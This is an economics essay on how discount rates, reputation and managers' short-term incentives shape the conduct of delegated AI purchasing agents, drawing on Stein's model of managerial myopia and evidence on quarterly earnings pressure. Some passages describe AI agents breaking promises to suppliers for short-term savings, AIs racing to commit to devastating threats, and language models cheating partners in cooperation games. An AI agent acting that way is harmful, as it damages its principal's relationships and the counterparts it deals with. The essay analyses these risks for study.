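# Short-sighted principals and the patience of the AI agents that act for them

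## Why an agent's patience matters to its reputation

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal on someone's behalf and chooses its own steps. In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect such agents to search, negotiate and pay on behalf of consumers and firms. They count business procurement among the promising uses, because a buyer there has more to read and compare than a person can manage. Like a human buyer, a purchasing agent will have chances to save money by breaking a promise. Suppose it has promised a supplier of steel brackets a year of orders at a fixed price, and in March another firm, clearing out a warehouse, offers the same brackets for much less. If the agent breaks its promise, it saves money at once, but the first supplier will then want payment in advance, or a higher price, in every later year.

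Whether breaking the promise is worthwhile depends on how much those later years count. Stating this exactly requires a few terms. The *principal* is the person or organisation that an agent acts for and that receives the gains and losses, which here is the company that needs brackets. A *delegated AI agent* is an AI system that negotiates, sets prices, buys or sells for a principal. A *counterpart* is anyone the agent deals with who can later refuse to deal or demand worse terms. An agent's *reputation* is what counterparts believe about its future conduct because of its past conduct. The *discount rate* is the yearly rate at which someone marks down future gains and losses. The *discount factor*, written d, is the value of a gain one period from now relative to the same gain today, and it lies between 0 and 1. A yearly discount rate r gives a yearly discount factor of 1/(1 + r), so someone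 who discounts at 25% a year has a d of 0.8. Patience here means a d close to 1.

### The condition for keeping a promise

Call the one-off gain from breaking the promise G, and the loss in every later period L. Seen from today, next year's loss weighs dL, the following year's d²L, the one after that d³L, and so on without end. To add these up, write S for d + d² + d³ + … and multiply by d, which gives the same series without its first term. Subtracting leaves S − dS = d, so S = d/(1 − d). Keeping the promise therefore pays if

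G ≤ L × d/(1 − d).

Suppose the supplier's harder terms would cost the company $10,000 a year. With d = 0.9, the multiplier is 0.9/0.1 = 9, so the promise is worth keeping against any saving up to $90,000. With d = 0.5, the multiplier is 1, and the limit falls to $10,000. If the warehouse offer saves $40,000, only the more patient buyer stays, although both face the same supplier and the same prices. Since d/(1 − d) equals 1/r, the promise holds as long as G is at most L/r. Equivalently, the buyer keeps the promise if d is at least G/(G + L).

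This version assumes that the supplier never forgets. If the harder terms last only three years, the multiplier drops from 9 to about 2.4 at d = 0.9, but only from 1 to about 0.9 at d = 0.5. A shorter memory therefore weakens the incentive most for patient agents, who had the strongest reason to behave. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, treat this as a design problem, since someone has to decide whether an AI agent that once broke a contract, perhaps by accident, should stay on a blacklist permanently. They also warn that agents may be able to erase or falsify their records. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists accurate monitoring and patient players as the requirements of a reputation mechanism, and the two have similar effects in this calculation. If counterparts learn of a breach only half the time, the expected loss halves, and so does the largest temptation the agent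 will resist.

The condition also doesn't guarantee that anyone will behave well. In *CoopEval*, a benchmark of cooperation among language models, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that repeated play can sustain cooperation between selfish players if another round is likely enough. But they also note that universal cheating remains a stable outcome of the same game. L exists only if counterparts treat promise-keepers better than promise-breakers.

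### When the relationship may end

In their experiments, Tewolde and colleagues use a weighted coin after each round to decide whether there will be another, instead of asking players to discount money over time. The chance of continuing serves as d. Their prisoner's dilemma gives each player 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3. A player who cheats a cooperator therefore gains 1 point now and, if the partner never forgives, loses 1 point in every later round. The condition then requires a continuation probability of at least one half. The main experiments used 0.8, which gives a multiplier of 4, well above the 1 needed.

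A business discounts next year's money at a rate r, and it may not be there next year to receive it. The *exit hazard*, h, is the chance per unit of time that the principal stops caring about the relationship, through sale, failure or replacement. If h is the same every year, next year's loss is multiplied by (1 − h)/(1 + r), the following year's by the square of this, and so on. The sum has the same form as before, but with a higher discount rate, (r + h)/(1 − h) instead of r. This is close to r + h for small hazards, and exactly r + h in continuous time, where h is a constant rate.

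Take a company that discounts at 5% a year. With no risk of exit, its multiplier is 20. Add a 10% yearly chance of exit and the multiplier falls to 6, although nobody's taste for money now over money later has changed. An outsider who watched only the company's conduct would infer a discount rate of nearly 17%. That figure is the *effective discount rate*: the rate that an agent's conduct reveals once incentives, instructions and the chance of an early end are counted. (Faster dealing pulls the other way, since less can go wrong between one deal and the next.)

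### Commitment races and the restraint of reputation

An agent can bind itself to a threat as well as to a promise. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that going back on it becomes impossible or costly. When both sides of a bargain can do this, each may hurry to bind itself to a tough demand before the other does. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, calls this a *commitment race* and illustrates it with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, because the other must then swerve. If both do so at once, they crash. Hurrying also leads each side to commit before it has thought enough. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullying but have slightly different ideas of what a fair demand is, and years later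 end up locked into all-out war. He expects software to make such commitments more easily than people do, since a program can alter its own code.

Reputation gives an agent with many future counterparts a reason to hold back. A purchasing agent that commits to "half price or we never deal again" may win that negotiation, but once word gets round, other suppliers will pad their quotes, ask for deposits or stay away. If N counterparts hear of it and each costs the principal the same small amount every year, the yearly loss L is N times that amount. Twenty counterparts and a discount factor d of 0.5 restrain the agent slightly more than two counterparts and a d of 0.9. A wide audience can therefore make up for a good deal of impatience, but not for all of it, since at d = 0.05 the future losses from all twenty counterparts together matter about as much to the agent as a single year's loss from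 one of them.

An agent could in principle also benefit from a reputation for carrying out threats. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* judges this less viable in many cases, because the agent must bear the losses from carrying out its threats and also escape later punishment. *The Commitment Races problem* grants that concern for reputation prevails in most ordinary dealings, where the stakes are low. Even someone who cares only about consequences will not hand lunch money to a bully if that invites more bullying. Kokotajlo doubts that this holds for advanced AI, whose threats could be devastating enough to outweigh any concern for later dealings. Some AI bullies may also be hard to retaliate against, and an AI may not believe that it lives among other powerful agents who would exploit a show of weakness. In the terms used above, these are cases of a very large G, a small L and an N near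 zero. Formal work has not settled the matter. Anthony DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* has only two agents interact at a time, and he notes that it therefore does not explicitly account for reputational incentives.

There is some experimental evidence on whether reputation restrains language models, and it is discouraging. Tewolde and colleagues had six models play four games in which players gain in the short run by cheating, and told each model to maximise its own points. On a scale where 0 means that everyone cheats and 1 means that everyone cooperates, the models averaged 0.07 in one-off games and 0.59 when they played the same partner repeatedly. When partners changed every round but each player could see the new partner's recent record, the average was only 0.32, and it fell to 0.23 when the record also covered the partner's earlier partners.

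The models punished partners who had cheated in the previous round by cheating them 80% to 100% of the time, but they did not reward cooperation. They cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no history. If a good reputation brings no benefit, even a patient agent has no reason to protect it.

The researchers also varied the chance of another round in the prisoner's dilemma, using three values from 0.7 to 0.9. With fixed partners this made no difference, which is consistent with the theory because all three values are well above the one half it requires. With changing partners, cooperation was higher when another round was less likely, which goes against the theory. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and played for points, so the result may not carry over to newer models or to real suppliers. It does show that a visible record and a high chance of future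 rounds are not enough by themselves to ensure cooperation.

### Whose patience?

This reasoning assumes that whoever makes the decision also bears the loss, but a delegated AI agent does not. When the bracket supplier raises its price, the company pays. Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that an AI agent has no reputational capital to protect, no income to lose and no freedom to forfeit. Its behaviour follows from training objectives, safety rules, the developer's standing instructions and the user's requests. Kolt (2026) reaches a similar view from law and economics in *Governing AI Agents*. Pay and penalties steer human agents through their self-interest, but AI agents do not value money by default. Developers could give them such an interest, but Kolt warns that this would create the conflicts between agent and principal that agency law exists to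 contain. For instance, a purchasing agent with its own money at stake might overpay suppliers to protect its reputation.

If the objection is right, the d in the formula may belong to someone other than the agent. Drawing on earlier legal work, Kolt mentions one candidate besides the principal, the producers of AI systems, who may be highly sensitive to their own reputations and could train their agents to take account of them. The law could also decide who bears the loss, and Hadfield and Koh sketch two ways to do this. A registration scheme could tie every agent that signs a contract to an identified person or company who answers for it and so bears the loss. Or the law could treat agents somewhat like corporations, with assets in their own name that a court can seize. Only then would the agent have something of its own to lose, and it would still have to care about losing it.

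That leaves three possible sources of the agent's patience: the principal's interests, the instructions or score given to the agent, and the dispositions the model acquired in training.

The principal's interests, including the exit hazard, determine which choice is best for the principal, but they do not by themselves determine what the agent does. A family firm that plans to trade for another thirty years can deploy a purchasing agent that has no information about that plan. It can also be unclear whose interests an agent serves, since, as Cheong and colleagues stress, model trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape its behaviour.

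Instructions and scores affect the agent's patience more directly. If an owner scores an agent on savings up to 31 December, the agent in effect has a d of zero for everything after that date, whatever the owner would want on reflection. Hadfield and Koh observe that AI agents are typically trained on narrow goals, such as the number of customers served. Much cooperation within and between human firms rests on informal understandings that people honour to preserve their future relationship, and a narrow score leaves out the value of that relationship.

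Trained dispositions may persist across principals and tasks. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* argues that a model's character traits can be largely independent of its assigned goals. It reports an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which populations of models played a repeated cooperation game over many generations, all under the same rules. Cooperation stayed at around 80% to 90% among Claude models, started near 70% and declined among GPT-4 models, and often fell below 60% among Gemini models.

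Patience can be measured similarly. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) uses the standard method of behavioural economics, forced choices between a smaller reward sooner and a larger one later. If a model values money in proportion to the amount and is indifferent between $100 now and $125 in a year, it has a d of 0.8. That number may not hold from one setting to the next, since researchers dispute whether language models have stable preferences at all.

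The owner's interests, the agent's score and the model's trained habits can easily favour different choices. Suppose the bracket supplier's harder terms again cost $10,000 a year, starting next year. An owner who discounts at 5% is better off keeping the promise unless breaking it saves more than $200,000. A score that covers only this year's costs rewards breaking it for any saving at all. A model with a trained d of 0.8, following its own habits, would keep the promise against savings of up to $40,000. If breaking the promise saves $30,000, only the score favours breaking it. If it saves $100,000, the model's habits favour breaking it too, against the owner's interests. To find out which of the three governs the agent, an experimenter has to change one and hold the other two fixed.

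## Stein's model of a manager who borrows from next year's earnings

A manager, not the owners, usually writes the instructions for a large company's purchasing agent, and the manager may be in more of a hurry than the owners are. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) shows how this can happen even when everyone is rational and nobody is especially impatient. The manager in Stein's model cares about both the company's long-run earnings and today's share price. Even a slight concern for the share price produces *myopia*, which means giving up a larger later gain for a smaller early one, measured against the true long-run interest of the principal, here the shareholders.

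### Earnings and the hidden loan

In Stein's model, a company's natural earnings are what it would earn if nobody manipulated the figures. They have a permanent part and a transitory part. A new customer who will order for decades raises the permanent part, while a burst pipe in the warehouse lowers the transitory part for one year. Neither the manager nor investors can observe the two parts separately, so investors forecast future earnings from a weighted average of past ones, in which the current year has weight a.

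The value of a depends on how noisy earnings are. If k is the variance of the permanent shocks divided by the variance of the transitory ones, then a = √(k²/4 + k) − k/2. When the two variances are equal, a is about 0.62. When permanent shocks have about an eighth of the variance of transitory ones, a is about 0.3, so investors treat about 30 cents of each unexpected dollar of earnings as lasting.

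The manager can also raise this year's earnings by an amount b at the expense of next year's, by selling an asset too early or skipping an investment that would have paid off. Next year's earnings then fall by c(b). The first dollar raised this way lowers next year's earnings by 1 + r dollars, where r is the discount rate on the company's shares, because the manager first gives up the projects that barely earn r. Each further dollar lowers them by more, because the manager has to give up better projects. Shareholders would be best off with b = 0. Investors see only total earnings, which are natural earnings plus this year's b, minus the reduction caused by last year's b.

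### The manager's choice

At the start of the year the manager owns some shares. The company pays out all its earnings as a dividend, after which the manager sells a fraction p of the shares at the market price and keeps the rest for good. If V is the market value of the company, the manager wants to maximise

this year's earnings + p × V + (1 − p) × next year's earnings/(1 + r).

Later years drop out because the hidden loan falls due after one year. Borrowing one more dollar now has three effects. This year's earnings rise by $1. Investors raise their forecast of every future year's earnings by a dollars, which adds a/r to the value of the company, and the manager gains p × a/r from this on the shares sold. Next year's earnings fall by c′(b), the cost of the last dollar borrowed, and the manager bears that loss only on the shares kept, so it counts for (1 − p) × c′(b)/(1 + r). The manager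 goes on borrowing until the gains equal the loss:

1 + p·a/r = (1 − p) × c′(b)/(1 + r).

Rearranging gives Stein's condition:

c′(b) = [(1 + r)/(1 − p)] × [1 + p·a/r].

A company's *hurdle rate* is the lowest return at which it will accept an investment, and here it equals c′(b) − 1. If p is zero, the hurdle rate is r. Suppose instead that r is 10%, the manager sells 5% of the shares (p = 0.05), and a is 0.3. The first bracket is 1.1/0.95, or about 1.158. The second is 1.15, because an extra dollar of earnings adds $3 to the company's value and the manager collects 15 cents of that. Their product is about 1.33, so the manager turns down any hidden investment that returns less than about 33%, even though nobody's own discount rate is above 10%.

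The hurdle rate rises quickly with both p and a, as these values for r = 10% show:

| Fraction sold, p | a = 0 | a = 0.3 | a = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.05 | 16% | 33% | 51% |
| 0.10 | 22% | 59% | 96% |
| 0.20 | 38% | 120% | 203% |

The 33% applies to a sacrifice that costs the company money next year and never again. A damaged reputation usually costs money for longer. Take the bracket supplier whose harder terms would cost $10,000 a year for ever. An owner who discounts at 10% keeps the promise unless breaking it saves more than $100,000. The manager counts each dollar saved now as $1.15 and each dollar of later loss as 95 cents, so the manager's limit is about $82,600. An owner with a discount rate of about 12% would have the same limit. The manager in effect marks down everything after this year once, by about 17%, and from then on discounts at the ordinary 10%.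 Behavioural economists call this pattern present bias. It makes the manager look very impatient about next year and only slightly impatient about the next thirty, so for a long-lived reputation the 33% overstates the problem. (Stein admits that his manager is a little inconsistent, planning every year to keep the remaining shares and then selling some the year after. He suggests thinking of a succession of managers, each of whom would apply the markdown afresh.)

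### Why investors are not fooled and the manager cannot stop

Investors know the manager's incentives, so they too can work out b and correct the reported earnings for it. In equilibrium their correction is exactly right, and the share price reflects the company's true prospects, including the waste caused by the borrowing. The manager still borrows, even though it deceives nobody.

An example shows why that doesn't happen. Suppose an owner-manager holds the whole company and sells a twentieth of it each year, with r and a as before. Suppose also that the first dollar borrowed costs $1.10 the next year, and that the cost of each further dollar rises evenly, reaching $1.33 when the company has borrowed $10 million. The company then borrows $10 million every year and pays about $12.2 million for it the year after.

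If the manager stops borrowing this year but can't prove it to investors, earnings fall $10 million short of what they expected. Investors assume that 30% of the shortfall, or $3 million a year, is permanent, and they cut their valuation of the company by $30 million. The manager loses $10 million in dividends and $1.5 million on the shares sold. Next year's saving is worth $10.5 million to the manager, after discounting and counting only the shares kept. The manager therefore loses $1 million by stopping, even though the company gains about $1 million.

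If the company could convince investors that it had stopped borrowing for good, it would gain about $11.6 million in present value. But once investors believed this, every dollar secretly borrowed could add $3 to the company's value, so the manager would start again. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma. He calls it a signal-jamming model because the manager interferes with the earnings figure that investors learn from.

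### Investments that outsiders cannot see

The borrowing depends on b being hidden from investors. If they could observe it, they would subtract next year's cost from the share price at once. The manager would then bear that cost on every share, sold or kept. The condition would become c′(b) = 1 + r, and there would be no borrowing. Stein therefore expects managers under pressure to cut spending that outsiders cannot tell apart from ordinary running costs, but to spare a long-term investment such as a new factory, which anyone can identify in the accounts.

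His example is a company that temporarily puts more resources into looking after its clients. This is an investment because the company expects loyalty in return, but accountants may record it as a rise in operating expenses and investors may see it as falling profitability. When customers find it hard to switch suppliers, a company can also invest in market share by charging less for a while, but a myopic manager will charge too much.

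Froot, Perold and Stein's *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* compares two hypothetical companies that each consider spending $100 million on research that will bring in $300 million. Company A's shareholders understand the project as well as its managers do, so the company's value rises by $200 million at once. Company B's shareholders see only that earnings have fallen by $100 million. They suspect that the existing business is failing, and the share price may fall.

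Keeping a promise to a supplier is closer to Company B's project. When a purchasing agent turns down the cheap warehouse offer, the accounts record the higher bill for brackets but not the supplier's trust. But an AI agent leaves a detailed record of its dealings, so a company could publish how often its agents kept their agreements. If investors believed the figures, the manager would have less reason to break promises to save money.

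Stein describes one case in which a change in accounting rules seems to have reduced investment. Analog Devices, a semiconductor manufacturer, set up a subsidiary in 1980 to finance small technology firms, and by the end of 1984 it had invested more than $28 million in over a dozen of them. Analog carried these stakes at cost, so the firms' research spending did not reduce its reported earnings. In 1985 a new accounting standard required Analog to include their expenses. The subsidiary's new investments fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while Analog's in-house research budget kept growing. This is only one company, which may have cut back because the ventures had disappointed, and Stein himself calls the case only suggestive.

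### Jensen's objection

Stein wrote against a view that many economists held, and whose best-known advocate was Michael Jensen of Harvard Business School. In *The Free Cash Flow Theory of Takeovers*, Jensen observes that managers find it hard to abandon strategies they have spent years on, even when these no longer help the company. If the share price falls, a buyer may be drawn to take over the company and replace them. Jensen grants that some managers are short-sighted, but he thinks this happens when they own little stock and their pay depends on accounting profit, or when they misunderstand what moves share prices. His diagnosis implies that managers should care more about the share price, which in Stein's model raises p and makes short-sightedness worse.

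Jensen's evidence concerns the stock market rather than managers. Investors pay high prices for start-ups with little current profit, such as the biotechnology company Genentech. McConnell and Muscarella found that, outside the oil industry, share prices rise when companies announce more investment. Economists at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, studied 324 firms and found a similar rise after announcements of more research spending. They found no sign that firms did less research when large institutions held more of their shares.

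Stein accepts that investors welcome investment, but argues that managers may still invest too little. If investors know that a manager approves only projects returning more than 33%, they learn from each announcement that the company has found an exceptional project, and the share price rises more than it would if the manager's hurdle were 10%. Both theories therefore predict that the price will rise on investment news. The findings on research spending don't distinguish the theories well either, because companies report that spending on its own line, where investors can see it.

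Stein's answer on start-ups uses the weight a. If a company's future depends on a drug that does not yet exist, this year's earnings contain almost no information about it, so a is near zero and inflating earnings does little for the share price. At an established manufacturer, a is higher and inflating earnings raises the share price more. Stein adds that merging a biotechnology firm with a mature business could expose the research budget to cuts when the mature side needs current profit. Even a start-up with a = 0 has a hurdle rate of 16% when p = 0.05, because a manager who sells shares leaves the buyers to bear part of next year's fall in earnings.

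These replies defend the theory but also make it hard to refute. Stein concedes that conventional accounting data cannot rule out the most important kinds of myopia, so empirical tests need other data. His model also leaves out the waste that worries Jensen. Froot and colleagues, Stein among them, acknowledge that hostile takeovers may do more good than harm even if they reduce investment somewhat. Much later, Roe reviewed the evidence that stock markets shorten companies' horizons in *Corporate Short-Termism* and found it too weak to justify shielding boards from shareholders any further. That conclusion is compatible with Stein's model, since shielding managers may do more harm than the distortion it removes.

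Both men assumed that share prices are right on average. Hellwig (2026), in *The Inefficient Markets Hypothesis*, drops that assumption and explains short-sightedness without a manager who acts against the shareholders' wishes. In his model, the first shareholders control the company and later sell it to others. They invest too much when they hope to sell at an inflated price, and shut down profitable projects when the market is too pessimistic. All the shareholders are rational and forward-looking. If Hellwig is right, making managers obey their shareholders would not be enough to make a company patient. He also finds that giving shareholders more power can leave the whole economy worse off.

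### What p stands for

Stein's description of p as a fraction of shares sold is mainly for convenience. It can also represent the chance of a takeover that forces the manager to sell at the market price, a need to raise money by issuing new shares, or a link between pay and the share price. The takeover case comes from his earlier paper, *Takeover Threats and Managerial Myopia* (Stein, 1988), where he argues that a spell of low earnings can lead poorly informed shareholders to undervalue a company, so that a buyer gets it too cheaply. Managers protect themselves by keeping current profit up.

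Takeovers give one rough estimate of p. According to Froot and colleagues, about 10% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, changed hands in the 1980s in deals that began as hostile bids, or about 1% a year. With p = 0.01 and the other numbers unchanged, the hurdle rate is 14%, so takeovers alone would leave an average company's rate far below 33%. Share turnover gives far too high an estimate. At the end of the 1980s about half the shares on the New York Stock Exchange changed hands each year, and setting p at 0.5 would put the hurdle rate at 450%. Froot and colleagues point out that turnover can be high even when most owners are in no hurry to sell. If a tenth of the shares change hands five times a year and the rest never move, turnover is 50%.

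In a company that runs AI agents, p applies first to the people who set the agents' goals. A manager whose bonus depends on the December share price can score a purchasing agent on this quarter's costs, and the agent will then act on the manager's hurdle rate even though it has no information about the share price. In a private company, a funding round planned for the spring could have the same effect.

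Some features of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, raise p and others lower it. The company priced its first public share offering on 18 November at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026). Existing holders sold 2.4% of the 980 million shares on offer, and the company sold the rest for about $79 billion before fees, which gave it a direct interest in that day's price. Takeover pressure, by contrast, should be slight. According to ABC News' *What investors should know about Anthropic's unusual IPO* (2026), seven founders were to hold 50.1% of the votes, enough to decide on any sale of the company, and a trust charged with its long-term mission can elect or remove most of the board. But insiders also hold billions of shares that they cannot sell yet (MarketWatch, *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO*, 2026), and the price will matter more to them as those restrictions end.

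The weight a is harder to judge. Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but most of it was an accounting effect of convertible debt, so the figure is little help in predicting future profit. Investors may extrapolate from revenue growth instead, in which case a manager would be tempted to inflate revenue. These incentives don't establish that anyone at Anthropic has acted on them.

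The model may also apply to a vendor that supplies a client's AI agent, with the vendor in the manager's place and the client in the investors'. The client often can't tell whether low prices came from skilful bargaining or from promises the agent broke, so it judges the agent by the latest savings. If the contract is up for renewal, the vendor gains by tuning the agent to squeeze suppliers now. A client that suspects this will give less credit for the savings it sees, and a vendor whose agent treats suppliers fairly will then look worse than it is.

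## Companies under pressure from quarterly earnings

Researchers could not tell from ordinary financial accounts whether managers behave as Stein's model predicts, so later researchers used other evidence, such as confidential surveys and injury records. Most found that managers do give up some future profit to improve current earnings, though the amounts look small compared with the worst case Stein's formula allows.

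American public companies report their profits every three months. Before each report, analysts at banks and brokers forecast the profit per share, and investors compare the result with the average forecast. A company can avoid a narrow miss by postponing a small amount of spending. Suppose a company with 100 million shares is heading for a profit of 49 cents a share when analysts expect 50. It needs another $1 million of after-tax profit. At a tax rate of 21%, it can get that by postponing about $1.3 million of research, because accounting rules treat most research spending as a cost in the year it occurs.

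### What finance executives admit to

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, asked roughly 400 finance executives what they would do if their company was on course to miss its quarterly earnings target. About 80% said they would cut spending such as research, advertising and maintenance, and more than half would delay a new project even if that sacrificed a little value. Separately, 78% said they would give up at least a little long-term value for smoother earnings. Most of these would make only a small sacrifice, and only 2% of all respondents would make a large one. The SEC, the American market regulator, repeats the 78% figure in *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), its proposal to let companies report half-yearly.

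These are answers to hypothetical questions, and nobody put a dollar figure on "small". The executives may also have found it easier to admit to postponing advertising than to manipulating the accounts, since the Enron fraud was still recent. Some 86% agreed that meeting earnings benchmarks builds credibility with the capital market, so they saw themselves as protecting a reputation. But that reputation is with investors, and a manager can protect it by letting down suppliers, staff or customers, who are often the ones hurt when a company strains to meet a quarterly target.

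### One cent either side of the forecast

In *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (2023), the economist Stephen Terry compared companies whose profit just met the analysts' forecast with companies that just missed it. The two groups should be much alike, but research budgets grew more slowly at the companies that just met the forecast, and these companies also innovated less afterwards. Managers who just missed the forecast received lower pay, which gives managers a motive to hold back research spending to meet it. Chance delays, such as a laboratory opening late, also raise that year's profit, but they are unlikely to explain the pattern because they would not cluster exactly at the forecast.

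Research is also spending that investors can see. If managers trim even this, they may trim less visible things more.

Terry estimated the effect on the whole economy with a model in which growth comes from research and each company's discoveries also help others. He found that short-term pressure slows growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year and lowers overall welfare by about 1%. After fifty years, the slower growth would leave the economy about 2.5% smaller than it would otherwise be. In his model, the pressure also has a benefit, because it discourages managers from spending the company's money on themselves.

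Steven Kaplan doubts that short-termism has done much damage. In *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2018), he points out that critics have called companies short-sighted since around 1980, so the long run that companies supposedly neglected has already arrived. If companies had passed up good investments for decades, their profits should have fallen, but profits were near record highs as a share of the economy. Venture capital funds should also have earned high returns on the projects that public companies passed up, but their returns have been unexceptional since the late 1990s. Roe adds that American companies' research spending has risen relative to the economy over the same decades.

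Kaplan's findings are good evidence against the idea that quarterly reporting has crippled American business. But nobody could detect a loss as small as the 0.05 points of growth Terry estimates in national profit figures, which taxes, technology and market power also affect, so Kaplan and Terry could both be right.

Some cuts in research may even give investors accurate information. *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior* (Aghamolla, Fang and Fu, 2026) considers a company whose share price has fallen for a reason the manager knows is temporary. The manager can't prove this, since the evidence concerns growth prospects that outsiders can't check. But a sound company can cut research and meet its forecast, while a company with lasting damage would find it costly to do the same. Investors who see the forecast met can therefore infer that the company is probably sound.

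To test this, they used a scandal that broke in September 2003, when American regulators began investigating several families of mutual funds for illegal trading. Savers withdrew their money and the funds had to sell shares, which pushed down the share prices of companies that had done nothing wrong. Companies in which these funds held larger stakes were more likely to meet or narrowly beat forecasts by cutting research. A one-standard-deviation increase in the funds' stake raised the likelihood by 16.4 percentage points, compared with a sample average of 11.2%. Companies that beat their forecasts by a wide margin showed no such pattern, as the theory predicts, because they did not need the signal.

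Among companies with large exposure to the scandal, those that cut research and met the forecast also had better share returns over the next three years than similar companies whose troubles were more likely to be permanent. This suggests that the companies that cut research were sounder to begin with, but it doesn't show that the research they dropped was worthless. In the model, that research was worth doing, and the company would invest more if its manager could prove that the trouble was temporary. The pressure that Stein described still matters alongside signalling, since Aghamolla and colleagues found that companies used the signal more when their managers had more reason to worry about the short-term share price.

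Companies that cut research to meet an earnings forecast harm their own future. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) examines whether the pressure to meet forecasts also harms employees, using company earnings and workplace injury records from the federal safety regulator. When companies met or just beat their forecasts, injury rates were roughly 5% to 15% higher than when they missed or comfortably beat them. Employees also had heavier workloads in those periods, and discretionary spending was unusually low. Busy years, which could raise both profits and injuries, probably don't explain the pattern, because they should also raise injuries at companies that comfortably beat their forecasts.

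The link between forecasts and injuries was weaker where unions had a stronger presence, where workers' compensation premiums rose more with claims, and where the company did more business with the government. Each of these increases a careless employer's later losses. In the terms used earlier, workers are counterparts, and a larger L restrained managers under the same pressure to meet a forecast. This is encouraging for suppliers dealing with a hurried company's purchasing agent, because they can raise L even when they cannot influence the company's patience.

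### When managers can sell, and when shares don't trade

A more direct test of Stein's model would change only p, the weight that the manager puts on today's share price. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen came close in *Equity Vesting and Investment* (2017). Chief executives receive part of their pay in shares and options that they can't sell until a set date, when they "vest". The board usually sets the date several years ahead, so it is unlikely to reflect the company's investment opportunities in that quarter. When more of a chief executive's shares and options vested, growth in research and capital spending fell in the same quarter, and the company was more likely to issue optimistic earnings guidance.

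The timing makes this some of the most persuasive evidence that a manager's own exit can shorten a company's horizon. The harm may still be limited, since Aghamolla and colleagues note a later study by Edmans, Fang and Huang which found that such investment distortions reduce long-run value only modestly.

Private companies offer another comparison, because they have no share price to react to their quarterly profits. Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2015), in *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, matched private American companies with public ones of similar size in the same industry. The private companies invested 6.8% of their assets a year, compared with 3.7% for the public ones. They also responded more than three times as strongly when investment opportunities improved. The gap was widest in industries where share prices react most to earnings news, which is where the parameter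 *a* in Stein's model is high.

Their measure covers fixed assets such as buildings and machinery, which Stein expected managers to spare from cuts. *Investment Differences between Public and Private Firms* (Feldman, Kawano and colleagues, 2021) used corporate tax returns, which cover a more representative set of companies, and reversed the main result. It found that public companies invest more than comparable private ones, above all in research. Companies also shifted their investment towards research after they joined the stock market and away from it when they left. A listing brings in money as well as pressure, and comparing public and private companies cannot easily separate the effects of the two.

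### High hurdle rates

Companies' investment rules look like further evidence of impatience. Poterba and Summers (1995), in *A CEO Survey of U.S. Companies' Time Horizons and Hurdle Rates*, asked the chief executives of the thousand largest American companies what return they required on investments. The 228 who replied gave an average hurdle rate of 12.2% after inflation. Over the previous half-century, shareholders had earned roughly 7% a year after inflation, and lenders much less. Gormsen and Huber (2025), in *Corporate Discount Rates*, collected the discount rates that managers mention in conference calls with investors. These averaged in the mid-teens, well above the managers' estimates of their cost of capital, the return investors require for financing the company.

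Stein's formula can easily produce a gap like the one in the older survey. If shareholders require 7% and a is 0.3, a manager who sells just under 1% of the company each year will demand 12.2% on an investment that investors can't see. But formal hurdle rates apply mostly to projects that go before a board, such as a new factory, and investors can often see these projects. In Stein's model, p should not affect the return a manager demands on a project that investors can see.

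Even a perfectly patient owner could set a high hurdle for new projects, for any of three reasons. The people who propose projects tend to be optimistic about them. If they overstate next year's receipts by 5%, a project with a promised return of 15.5% will return only 10%, so a board that wants 10% should ask for 15.5%. A company may also have too few capable managers to run every worthwhile project, in which case it should take only the best. And when a project can wait until demand is clearer, starting now has to earn enough to make up for losing the chance to wait.

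The trend in Gormsen and Huber's figures also fits poorly with impatience as an explanation. As the cost of capital fell during the 2000s and 2010s, companies lowered their hurdle rates by much less, so the gap between the two widened. This could have happened without managers becoming more short-sighted, if they just left an old rule in place, which is easier for a company with little competition.

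A high hurdle rate could still make an AI agent impatient if someone copied it into the agent's instructions. Suppose a company has an 8% cost of capital and a 16% hurdle rate, and breaking its promise to the bracket supplier would bring harder terms that cost $10,000 a year for ever. At 8%, the company should keep its promise unless breaking it saves more than $125,000. An agent that discounts at 16% would break it for anything over $62,500. If the saving were $80,000, the agent's choice would cost the company $45,000 in present value. The company added the extra eight points to correct for optimistic forecasts, a correction that the supplier's future prices don't need.

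### Would fewer reports make companies more patient?

If quarterly targets cause some of the trouble, less frequent reports might relieve it. In May 2026 the SEC proposed to let companies replace their three quarterly reports with one half-yearly report, in addition to the annual one. This would partly restore the system that applied from 1955 until 1970, when the SEC switched from half-yearly to quarterly reports. The rule was still a proposal on 24 November, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) reported a group of Wharton professors' view that the SEC overstates the plan's benefits and understates its harms.

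In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting* (Atkins, 2026), the SEC chairman's main argument for the change is that it could persuade more companies to go public and stay public, not that it would encourage patience. The SEC estimates that a company would save $198,000 a year by replacing three quarterly filings, which cost $330,000, with one half-yearly filing, which costs $132,000. That may matter to a small company. But the SEC also cites research by Ewens and colleagues, who estimate that regulatory costs explain only about 7% of the fall since 2000 in the likelihood that a company goes public.

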